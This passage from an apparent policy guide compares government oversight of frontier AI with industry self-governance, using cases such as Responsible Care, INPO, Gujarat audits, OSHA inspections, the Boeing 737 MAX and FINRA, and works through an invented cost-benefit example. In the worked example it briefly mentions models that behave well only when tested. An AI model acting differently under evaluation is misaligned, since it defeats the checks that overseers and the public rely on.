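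A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms other people, who may never trace it to its source. If that is right, AI self-governance should work better against dangers that would hurt the company, such as the theft of its model weights, and worse against those that would hurt other people, such as the use of its model to help build a biological weapon. A single figure for S would not show this difference.

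In 2005 the association began requiring certification by outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Either study could have missed a small benefit, but both are reason for caution about AI proposals that mainly add an outside auditor, especially one who certifies that a company has procedures without testing whether they work.

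Responsible Care is probably the closest match for the planned Standards Authority, which also has no announced penalties. There are far fewer AI companies than chemical companies, so one that shirks is easier to notice, and each has more to lose if the industry's reputation collapses. But each can still leave the effort to the others, a problem Lenox (2004) discusses in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The chemical industry's failure came to light because a law already required plants to report their toxic emissions. AI has no comparable public record, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for years.

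### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, visit and grade every plant, and the chief executives hear how their plants compare with the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). King and Lenox report that he considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

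A government regulator backed up the peer pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every American power reactor and can close it. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing its licence.

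Insurance added to the pressure, because the operators' mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes all the operators contribute if an accident causes more damage than one plant's private policy covers, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) puts the private cover at $500 million, less than the insurance on a single large airliner. Private insurers had so little money at risk that they could hardly have disciplined the industry by themselves. Thomas adds that regulation and insurance existed before Three Mile Island and did not prevent it.

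The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. All the operators joined INPO at about the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a general problem in industries with few companies, and it would apply to AI too. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so some of the improvement would have happened without INPO. INPO and the NRC together still missed some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

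Like nuclear operators, frontier AI companies are few, and a disaster at one could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But AI companies face more competition than nuclear operators did in INPO's early years, when most operators sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by the state. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival, and one that shared a safety improvement gave away no advantage. An AI company that delays a model may lose both customers and its lead. Reactors also change more slowly than AI models, so what inspectors learn at one plant remains useful at others for years.

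Someone who cites INPO in support of self-governance is therefore describing an industry body backed by a licensing regulator, a combination that AI doesn't yet have. If the proposal under comparison would create such a regulator, INPO's record is better evidence about P than about S.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could lose their licences for a false report, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, which suggests that many auditors never took all the required samples.

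Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees.
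3. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better incentives made a difference even when the auditors were the same.

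Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28 percent. The dirtiest plants improved most, and they had good reason to, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. If it had punished nobody, more truthful audits might not have reduced pollution.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. For example, random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to cover the work. An auditor who hopes to be hired again can profit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone checks a few of the readings.

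Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes this partly to unusual local conditions, including years of court supervision and wide agreement, even among plants and auditors, that the old system had failed. American AI companies and their critics have no such agreement.

Credit-rating agencies, which usually charge the borrowers they rate, provide similar evidence from finance. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that in one agency, the staff who monitored complex debts after their sale judged them more accurately than the staff who had rated them for paying customers. The size of the gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors.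 The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

Governments had made this conflict more important by writing ratings into financial rules. Once a pension fund could buy only highly rated debt, a borrower who wanted to sell to it needed a high rating, accurate or not. An AI law that requires an audit before release would likewise create demand for auditors who approve everything. Accreditation helps only if the accrediting body checks the auditors' work, as Gujarat's engineers did.

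The FRONTIER Act's arrangement, in which a developer hires its own licensed verifier, closely resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. An estimate of P should allow for some leniency by verifiers unless the rules add independent checks or stop a company from dismissing a strict verifier.

The repeated tests may be the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an AI auditor's tests, and the overseer could publish how often the two teams disagreed. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can test frontier models and each would soon know several rivals' secrets. Two competent teams may also honestly disagree about what a model can do because one asked it better questions, whereas pollution has a measurable level.

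### What ordinary inspectors achieve

California's workplace-safety agency randomly chooses some of the companies it inspects. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Compared with the other companies, the inspected companies' injury rates fell by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and their injury costs fell by 26 percent. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

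The word "randomized" in the title slightly overstates the study's design. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which companies the inspecting agency had drawn its random sample from, so they had to construct the comparison group themselves. They matched companies by industry and region, and the two groups' injury rates had followed similar trends before the inspections.

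A later study of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) by the same three researchers supports the result. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) examined inspections that OSHA had assigned at random and found that inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer serious injuries over the next five years. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good.

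These are the effects at inspected workplaces. OSHA and the state agencies can visit less than 1 percent of the roughly 8 million workplaces they cover, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If inspections had no effect elsewhere, a 9 percent cut in injuries at 1 percent of workplaces would reduce total injuries by about 0.09 percent. An AI overseer would have an advantage over these agencies because it could visit every frontier developer many times a year.

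The California figure gives a rough check on the earlier example of an overseer that caught 10 of the 60 unsafe releases companies let through. If that overseer had the same proportional effect as the California inspections, it would catch between 5 and 6 of the 60, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 11. The sponsor's 10 is possible but near the top of that range, and a forecaster who keeps it should explain why AI inspectors would do better than California's.

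Inspections of AI companies could work better or worse than factory inspections. Inspectors could concentrate on a few AI companies and see much more of their work. But a factory inspector usually knows which machines injure people and can see a missing guard, while an inspector at an AI company is looking for a danger that may never have occurred. The finding about jobs doesn't help estimate the costs of AI oversight, because a factory can keep selling its products during a safety inspection, while an AI company may have to hold back a model until the review ends.

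### Delegating the work to the company

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the design better than anyone in the government, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers.

In the 2010s Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new version of the Airbus A320. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not learn of the change. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened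 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

Delegation weakened the detection link in this case, but the action link failed too. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so. Even a respected regulator with clear powers and its own estimate of the danger can hesitate when a major company's main product is at stake.

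In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the employees whom a manufacturer selects for this work, and it set penalties for managers who pressure them. It kept delegation, presumably because the FAA still lacked the engineers to do the work itself.

An AI overseer would face the same shortage of experts and would probably delegate work to the companies too. Any proposal that allows this should specify who can dismiss the people doing the checks, and whether the company must report changes it makes after a check. Reporting these changes may matter more for AI than for aircraft, because AI companies update their models so often.

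The main difference between aviation and AI is how people discover failures. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can recover the flight recorders and publish what went wrong. They traced the 737 MAX's fault to a particular piece of software within months. But if a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack, people may never learn that the model helped. The FAA can also rely on well-understood physics and decades of accidents, while an AI regulator has neither.

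### FINRA and its supervisor

Through FINRA, the government delegates oversight of stockbrokers to a whole industry instead of to one company. Thomas, a law student who wants a similar body for AI, attributes FINRA's influence to compulsory membership. A brokerage can't do business with the public unless it joins, so members don't lose customers to competitors outside the organisation when FINRA adopts a strict rule. FINRA has a budget of $1.3 billion. Its small rule changes take effect at once, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still reverse them.

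The SEC's support also solves a legal problem that limited Responsible Care. Competition law often prevents companies from agreeing to punish one another, which was one reason the chemical association relied on persuasion. Congress wrote the FINRA arrangement into law, so rival firms can enforce common standards without breaking antitrust rules. A voluntary AI standards body would lack that protection and might struggle to impose real penalties even if its members wanted them.

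FINRA has no comparison group either. Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly judged the model's advantages to outweigh its weaknesses, but the SEC depends on FINRA for work it would otherwise have to do itself, so its opinion isn't independent. The record also includes serious failures. In 1994 economists showed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profits high at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police the market, had not stopped them.

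Bernard Madoff ran a fraud for decades until it collapsed in 2008, even though he had been chairman of Nasdaq and the SEC had investigated him several times after receiving complaints. His prominence may have protected him. This weakens Thomas's suggestion that a fraudster like Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers and that a handful of AI companies would be easier to watch. An AI body with a dozen members would deal only with prominent companies, and expelling one of them would be a much bigger decision than expelling one of 3,000 brokerages.

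### What the cases support together

The case for sanctions is fairly strong where companies harm others. Pollution fell in Gujarat and injuries fell in California, and in both places the government could punish companies. Responsible Care had no penalties, and its members polluted no less than other companies. It does seem to have reduced accidents, which suggests that companies need less outside pressure when they would suffer from the harm too. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of effective programmes. King says this pressure can come from the threat of regulation or from campaigning organisations, so formal penalties may not be the only way to supply it.

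Letting a company choose or dismiss its auditor seems to be a bigger problem than industry money alone. Nuclear operators pay for INPO and brokers pay for FINRA, but no single operator or broker can take its business to a more lenient rival. Plants in Gujarat's reformed system still pay for their audits, at a fixed price. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends a stricter division for AI, in which companies may pay for shared testing equipment but no industry money funds the work of defining what counts as safe. Gujarat's results can't show whether that division is needed, because the auditors there never set the legal limits on pollution.

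Governments backed the oversight that succeeded in Gujarat, California and the nuclear industry, but also the oversight that failed at Boeing, at the credit-rating agencies and under Gujarat's old audit system. Government backing therefore looks more like a necessary condition for an industry body to work than a sufficient one. This conclusion is tentative because sanctions and government backing almost always occur together in these cases, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

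For the AI forecasts, this evidence lowers the probability of the improving path to 2028, in which voluntary schemes gain effective auditors and penalties. It also lowers P for any overseer that lets companies shop for a lenient auditor. But it gives little guidance on how large either adjustment should be. California's 9 percent concerns common injuries in ordinary businesses, so a forecast about AI catastrophes that uses it should have a considerably wider range.

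### "Like aviation"

Advocates of AI regulation often say that AI needs an overseer like aviation's. The comparison has merit, because American airlines went from 2009 to early 2025 without a major fatal crash. But that record is misleading as a forecast for a new AI regulator, because it reflects aviation's best years and leaves out the 737 MAX and the decades of crashes from which aviation learned. In terms of the grid, the forecast is something close to P*, but it gets presented as P because aviation's regulator really exists.

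A fair comparison with aviation would describe the whole system as it operates, including a regulator that relies on manufacturers' employees, independent investigators who publish the causes of accidents, and airlines that lose customers when their planes crash. The forecaster can then ask which of these an AI proposal would provide. A bill that creates an FAA for AI, but no independent investigators and no duty to report near misses, would omit much of what has helped people in aviation learn from accidents and near misses.

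Opponents should treat the 737 MAX with the same care. It was one of many aircraft that the FAA certified with manufacturers' help, so it shows that delegation can fail disastrously but not how often it fails. Without the FAA, Boeing would have faced the same competition from Airbus with even less outside checking. The crashes are a reason to lower the estimate of what an overseer achieves, but they aren't evidence that manufacturers would do better alone.

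## Weigh the options, with a worked example

Estimates of how many unsafe releases each side would stop are not enough to choose between them, because an overseer that stops more may also delay safe models, cost money and give officials a power they could misuse. The last step of the comparison is to list these effects and weigh them against each other.

### The criteria

| Criterion | What to estimate |
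|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm avoided | Deaths and damage from the few releases that could contribute to a disaster |
| Ordinary harm avoided | Frequent, smaller harms, such as fraud |
| Cost and delay | The overseer's budget, the companies' paperwork, and what users lose while they wait |
| Wrongly blocked models | Safe models that never come out, or come out with needless restrictions |
| Concentration of power | How much control over AI a few officials or executives hold, and how they could misuse it |
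| Legitimacy | Whether the people affected accept the decision maker's right to decide, and can replace it |
| Ease of reversal | How quickly and cheaply someone could undo the arrangement if it failed |

Every row applies to both sides. For example, letting an agency ban a model concentrates power, but so does letting an unelected chief executive decide alone whether to release one.

A proposal can do well on one row and badly on another for reasons its drafters can't control. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that strict British rules could deny people in Britain the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk. It also warns that doing nothing would leave the country with few tools to protect them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) asks for proportionate rules, whose burdens match the risk and do not curb innovation. Judging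 whether a burden matches the risk requires estimating both first, so proportionality isn't a separate, eighth criterion.

Some options can be ruled out early because they are no better than another option on any criterion and worse on at least one. Decision theorists call these options dominated, and Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near-consensus on discarding them.

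Choosing among the remaining options is harder. An analyst can put money values on the effects that can be valued that way, describe the others in words, and then ask how much those others would have to be worth to change the result. This is better than scoring each criterion out of ten and adding up the scores, which would make a month's delay count as much as a catastrophe unless someone had thought carefully about the weights.

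### Why more control is not always better

In *The New Comparative Economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues describe a trade-off in any attempt to control business. They use "disorder" for the harm that private parties do to one another, through fraud, accidents or monopoly pricing, and "dictatorship" for harm done by the state or through it, as when a regulator helps established companies keep out a competitor. A state with more power to prevent disorder also has more power to do harm itself.

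The institutional possibility frontier is a curve that shows the least disorder a society can achieve for each level of state abuse. Four strategies lie along it, and the best one has the smallest total loss from disorder and state abuse. The figures in this example are invented.

| Strategy | What it would mean for frontier AI | Loss from private harm | Loss from state abuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
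| Market discipline | Companies govern themselves to protect their reputations | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Private lawsuits | Victims sue for damages | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Regulation | An overseer inspects companies and can punish them | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| State ownership | The government builds the models | 30 | 80 | 110 |

Moving from lawsuits to regulation prevents 30 units of private harm and adds 15 of state abuse, so it is worth doing. Moving from regulation to state ownership would prevent only 10 more units of private harm and add 55 of state abuse. If the government were twice as abusive at every step, regulation would produce 90 units of total harm, the same as lawsuits. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about an overseer because one of them trusts the government less. Djankov and colleagues expect more regulation to be worthwhile where government is effective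 and the press is free.

More control can also increase both losses. Djankov and colleagues give the example of price controls, which let officials favour particular businesses and lead to queues and bribery. An understaffed AI licensing agency might have a similar effect. Models would wait for review, officials would choose which ones to review first, and a company might stop submitting its most capable models and use them internally without outside testing.

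Djankov and colleagues argue that no rule is ever fully enforced, so each point on their curve includes evasion and bribery. A proposal therefore can't be plotted on the curve as designed, only as it would work in practice.

They also apply the frontier to American history. After the Civil War, railways and large factories injured passengers and workers, and the companies could beat anyone who sued them by hiring better lawyers or bribing judges, so regulation became more valuable. Disorder may still have been worse under the new regulators than before the war, but Djankov and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the reforms failed, since industry had changed too. Likewise, AI incidents might increase after an overseer starts work only because the models have become more capable.

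### A worked example

A legislator is voting on a bill that would create an agency to review frontier models before release. All the inputs are invented, and the figures replace those in earlier examples. The chain starts with coverage because the vote decides enactment. "Action" includes the company's compliance.

| Invented input | Overseer as operated | Companies as operated |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9 | 1.0 |
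| Detection | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Action | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of unsafe releases stopped (the product) | 0.504 | 0.30 |

The companies test all their own models but often fail to act on what they find. The overseer would be added to the companies' own checks, so an unsafe model would have to get past both. Subtracting 0.30 from 0.504 to get 0.204 therefore doesn't measure what the bill would add.

If the two make their mistakes independently, the share of unsafe releases that gets through is

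(1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.30) = 0.496 × 0.70 = 0.347

Together, the bill and the companies stop 0.653. However, companies may relax once someone else is checking. Suppose they put in half as much effort and stop only 0.15 by themselves (also an invented figure). The share that gets through both is then 0.496 × 0.85 = 0.422, so together they stop 0.578. The bill therefore adds 0.578 − 0.30 = 0.278.

The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic, because the company and the overseer may miss the same problems, such as models that behave well only when tested. If so, the overseer will tend to miss the same models that the company missed.

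Suppose that nobody recognises the danger in 30 of every 100 unsafe models, and the overseer recognises it in the other 70. Its average detection rate is still 0.7. Of those 70, the relaxed companies stop 15. The overseer covers 0.9 of the remaining 55 and acts on 0.8 of those, which stops another 39.6. The total is 54.6 instead of 57.8, and the bill's contribution falls from 0.278 to 0.246. In the worst case, the overseer would stop every model that the companies stop, so the companies would add nothing and the bill's contribution would be only 0.204. An overseer can reduce this overlap by using different tests and looking for dangers that companies tend to neglect.

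### The break-even harm

Now suppose that the review delays every release, at a cost to society of $0.5 billion each, and that 1 percent of releases are unsafe. Over 100 releases, the delays cost $50 billion. One of those releases is unsafe, and the bill raises the chance of stopping it by 0.278. The bill therefore breaks even when an unsafe release does $180 billion of harm:

$50 billion ÷ 0.278 = about $180 billion

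This is an average, so most unsafe releases could do no harm. If one in a hundred led to a disaster costing $18 trillion and the rest did no harm, the average would be $180 billion.

The bill's designer might instead assume that the overseer will perform as designed and stop 0.90 of unsafe releases. With the companies still at 0.15, the two would together stop 1 − (0.10 × 0.85) = 0.915. The contribution would be 0.615, and the break-even harm would fall to about $81 billion. Judging the overseer as designed but the companies as operated thus biases the break-even harm downward by nearly $100 billion. A legislator who believes an unsafe release does $120 billion of harm on average would vote for the bill based on the designer's figure but against it based on the realistic one.

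An opponent can bias the result the other way by assuming that companies keep every promise. If companies would stop 0.80 on their own and would not relax at all, the overseer adds only 0.101, and the break-even harm rises to about $496 billion.

The cost of delay should be the loss to society. A company that launches a month late may lose sales to a rival, but the rival gains them, so much of that loss cancels out. The remaining loss falls mainly on people who would have used the better model sooner. The FRONTIER Act requires no approval before release, so its delay costs would be much lower than in this example, but it would probably also be less likely to stop an unsafe release in time.

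The same calculation should include safe models that the overseer blocks. If the overseer blocked 1 percent of safe models, and each blocked model meant a loss of $10 billion, that would add about $10 billion to the $50 billion, and the break-even harm would be $215 billion.

The agency's budget is small by comparison. At 20 frontier releases a year, the 100 releases would take five years, and an agency that spent $200 million a year would add $1 billion to the cost. Doubling its budget would add another $1 billion, but if the extra staff halved the delays, they would save $25 billion. A legislator who wants to limit the cost of oversight should therefore be wary of cutting the budget for reviewers.

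### Which input decides the verdict

The unsafe share and the degree of relaxation are guesses, so the legislator should vary them. The table gives the break-even harm per unsafe release, with all other inputs unchanged.

| Share of releases that are unsafe | Companies don't relax (0.30) | Companies relax by half (0.15) | Companies stop trying (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.4 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
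| 1% | $142 billion | $180 billion | $245 billion |
| 5% | $28 billion | $36 billion | $49 billion |
| 10% | $14 billion | $18 billion | $25 billion |

The most extreme relaxation raises the break-even harm by only 73 percent, while moving from the bottom row to the top row multiplies it by 100. If the legislator believes that an unsafe release does $200 billion of harm, the bill fails throughout the top row and succeeds throughout the bottom two. Relaxation changes the result only in the 1 percent row. The legislator should therefore try to find out whether the unsafe share is closer to 0.1 percent or 5 percent before commissioning a study of how companies respond to oversight.

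That share depends partly on what counts as unsafe. A broad definition makes unsafe releases more common but less harmful on average, and a narrow one does the opposite. The verdict depends only on the share multiplied by the average harm of an unsafe release, which gives the expected harm per release, so people can debate that number even if they disagree about what makes a model unsafe. With a contribution of 0.278 and a delay cost of $0.5 billion, the bill breaks even when the expected harm is 0.5 ÷ 0.278, or about $1.8 billion per release.

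It matters more whether companies relax their own checks when the overseer is weak. If they relax them by half, an overseer that stops less than about 18 percent of the unsafe models it would face (0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176) leaves the public less safe than before, so no estimate of the harm could justify the bill.

The last step is to weigh the criteria that have no price. If each unsafe release does $250 billion of harm, the bill's net benefit over 100 releases is 0.278 × 250 − 50, or about $20 billion. A legislator may fear that an agency with power over releases would favour the president's friends. If avoiding that danger is worth more than $20 billion to the legislator, that is a reason to vote no, or to add safeguards against favouritism and redo the calculation. If each unsafe release does $2 trillion of harm, avoiding the danger would have to be worth over $500 billion.

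### When nobody can defend the probabilities

Nobody knows what share of future models will be unsafe. Dominitz and Manski call a confident belief with no credible foundation "incredible certitude", and an exact probability of an AI catastrophe would often be an example. They also warn against "nihilism", the opposite error of treating everything as possible and ignoring credible evidence.

Legislators who use break-even values do not need to settle on a single probability. British officials call them switching values, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on them. A legislator may not know whether the unsafe share is 2 percent or 6 percent, but if the bill breaks even at 0.5 percent, the difference does not affect the decision.

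*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this approach to proposals for slowing AI. These proposals promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent and to delay progress by no more than a year, so that a rival country doesn't catch up. Both promises can hold only if safety research reduces the danger quickly enough, and nobody has measured how quickly it does.

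In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months and the whole task about 17.2 months. The schedule allows 30 months, so the promises are compatible only if safety research is at least 57 percent (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as the scenario assumes. The actual requirement is up to 21 percent higher, because the company also needs computing power to develop its models.

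At that higher productivity, one workable policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. These percentages are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and other forecasters would choose very different ones. They can still use Gan's method to identify the quantity they need to argue about.

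If the plausible range includes the break-even value and a choice is still necessary, two rules can be used without probabilities. Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option does in a given situation than the best option for that situation. Dominitz and Manski trace minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who objected in 1951 that maximin was too pessimistic because it considered only the worst case.

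Suppose that an unsafe release does $200 billion of harm, and that either 0.2 percent or 2 percent of releases are unsafe. The legislator's third option is to adopt the bill in stages. For the first 20 releases, the overseer would only collect reports and run tests, without delaying any release, at a cost of $0.05 billion each. If the evidence pointed to the higher share, full review would begin for the remaining 80. The table gives losses over 100 releases in billions of dollars. Its inputs, like the other figures in this example, are invented.

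| Option | Loss if 0.2% are unsafe | Loss if 2% are unsafe | Regret at 0.2% | Regret at 2% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-governance only | 28 | 280 | 0 | 61 | 61 |
| Full oversight at once | 67 | 219 | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Oversight in stages | 29 | 232 | 1 | 13 | 13 |

Maximin chooses full oversight at once, because its worst loss, 219, is the smallest of the three. Minimax regret chooses the staged version. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases. In climate economics, where researchers use both, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) finds that maximin is often too conservative.

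Minimax regret has a weakness too, because its result depends on which situations are listed. If an advocate of oversight adds a situation in which 10 percent of releases are unsafe, the regret from having no overseer rises to over $500 billion, far more than any other regret. An opponent can make the regret from having an overseer the largest by adding a situation in which each delay costs ten times as much. The legislator should therefore decide which situations are credible before calculating any regrets, and give reasons for including the extreme ones.

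### Adoption in stages

The staged option did well because it was cheap to start and because the example assumed that the first stage would reveal the true share. Counting unsafe releases would not reveal it, because even if 2 percent of releases are unsafe, there is a two-in-three chance that the first 20 include none (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). So the first stage has to collect evidence that accumulates faster, such as near misses.

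It also assumed that the second stage would begin when the evidence justified it. If the second stage never began and the unsafe share were 2 percent, the regret would be $62 billion, slightly more than from doing nothing. At that share, the expected regret is higher than the $39 billion that full oversight risks unless there is at least a 48 percent chance that the first stage detects the danger and the legislature then acts. Someone who expects Congress to stop after an easy first step therefore has a reason to prefer the full bill now.

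*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines one possible sequence. Companies would first notify the government before large training runs. As models became more capable, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually regulatory approval. Such a plan is easier to evaluate if the law specifies a review date, the evidence to be reviewed, and what happens if nobody acts. For example, the law could move to the second stage in January 2029 unless Congress votes to stop it, or only if Congress votes in favour. Moving automatically protects against inaction, but gives officials more power without a new decision by elected legislators.

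*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for adjusting the rules as evidence comes in. It models a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The company may care too little about harm to other people, and the regulator doesn't know exactly what the company wants or how it learns.

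Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator revises it as it learns more. A company that goes slower than the cap keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives later. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has only a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that both guarantees the best worst-case result and is one the regulator will still want to follow later.

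The proof assumes a regulator that wants what is best for society, can see how far the company has scaled up, and can impose an unlimited penalty for exceeding the cap. It therefore shows what a good regulator should do, which may differ from what a real one would do.

### Extra weight for irreversible harm

Many people think a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover should count for more than its deaths and damage alone. Nobody could learn from it, and it might prevent all later generations from existing. Waiting also has value if more evidence is coming, since a company that delays a model can still release it later.

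One objection is that the harm estimate may already include these losses. If $200 billion is an average that allows for a small chance of extinction and everything extinction would destroy, multiplying it counts those losses twice. Anyone who wants to add extra weight should do so openly and only to the irreversible part. In the worked example, if a tenth of the expected harm is irreversible, doubling the weight of that tenth lowers the break-even harm from $180 billion to about $163 billion. If all of it is irreversible, the figure falls to $90 billion.

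Delay can also do irreversible harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which is about AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and he believes that such an AI could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if death rates stayed at those of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

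(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the medical assumption. If people would gain only 20 years, it falls to 33 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while safety research continues, the best delay is often zero if the initial risk is low, and typically a few years if it is higher. The best delay is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but steady progress. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

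We can use his figures to calculate the break-even point for a single review. At 170,000 deaths a day, a one-month review would lead to about 5 million deaths if it delayed the AI's arrival by a full month and the AI would have saved all of those people. That is 0.06 percent of the roughly 8 billion people alive, so the review would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. A competent review might well do that for a model that could plausibly cause extinction. Reviewing most models would not reduce the risk that much, but delaying them would not lead to millions of deaths either.

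In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. He notes that his earlier work reached a different conclusion when it counted future generations, because their interests can justify even very long delays that make extinction less likely. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people will quote it as an argument for speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth, but thinks it worth working out as one component of a more complex view.

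An overseer could also do permanent harm. A government that controls the most capable AI might use it to stay in power, and a future legislature might then be unable to take that control away. A company that became more powerful than every government would be just as hard to remove. Any extra weight given to irreversible harm should apply to these dangers too, which favours arrangements in which someone else can still overrule whoever controls the models.

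## How to check someone else's comparison

Most people will read an article whose author has already reached a verdict rather than carry out the whole comparison themselves. They can test the article with a few questions. Which cells of the grid does the author compare? Is the baseline a forecast? Does the author fill a proposal's blanks with favourable guesses, or pick analogies because they turned out well? Does the author hold both sides to the same standard of proof? What does the author stand to gain?

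An argument that does badly on these questions may still have a true conclusion. The questions identify missing evidence, and part of the argument often holds once someone restates it to judge both sides by the same standard.

### The case against a regulator

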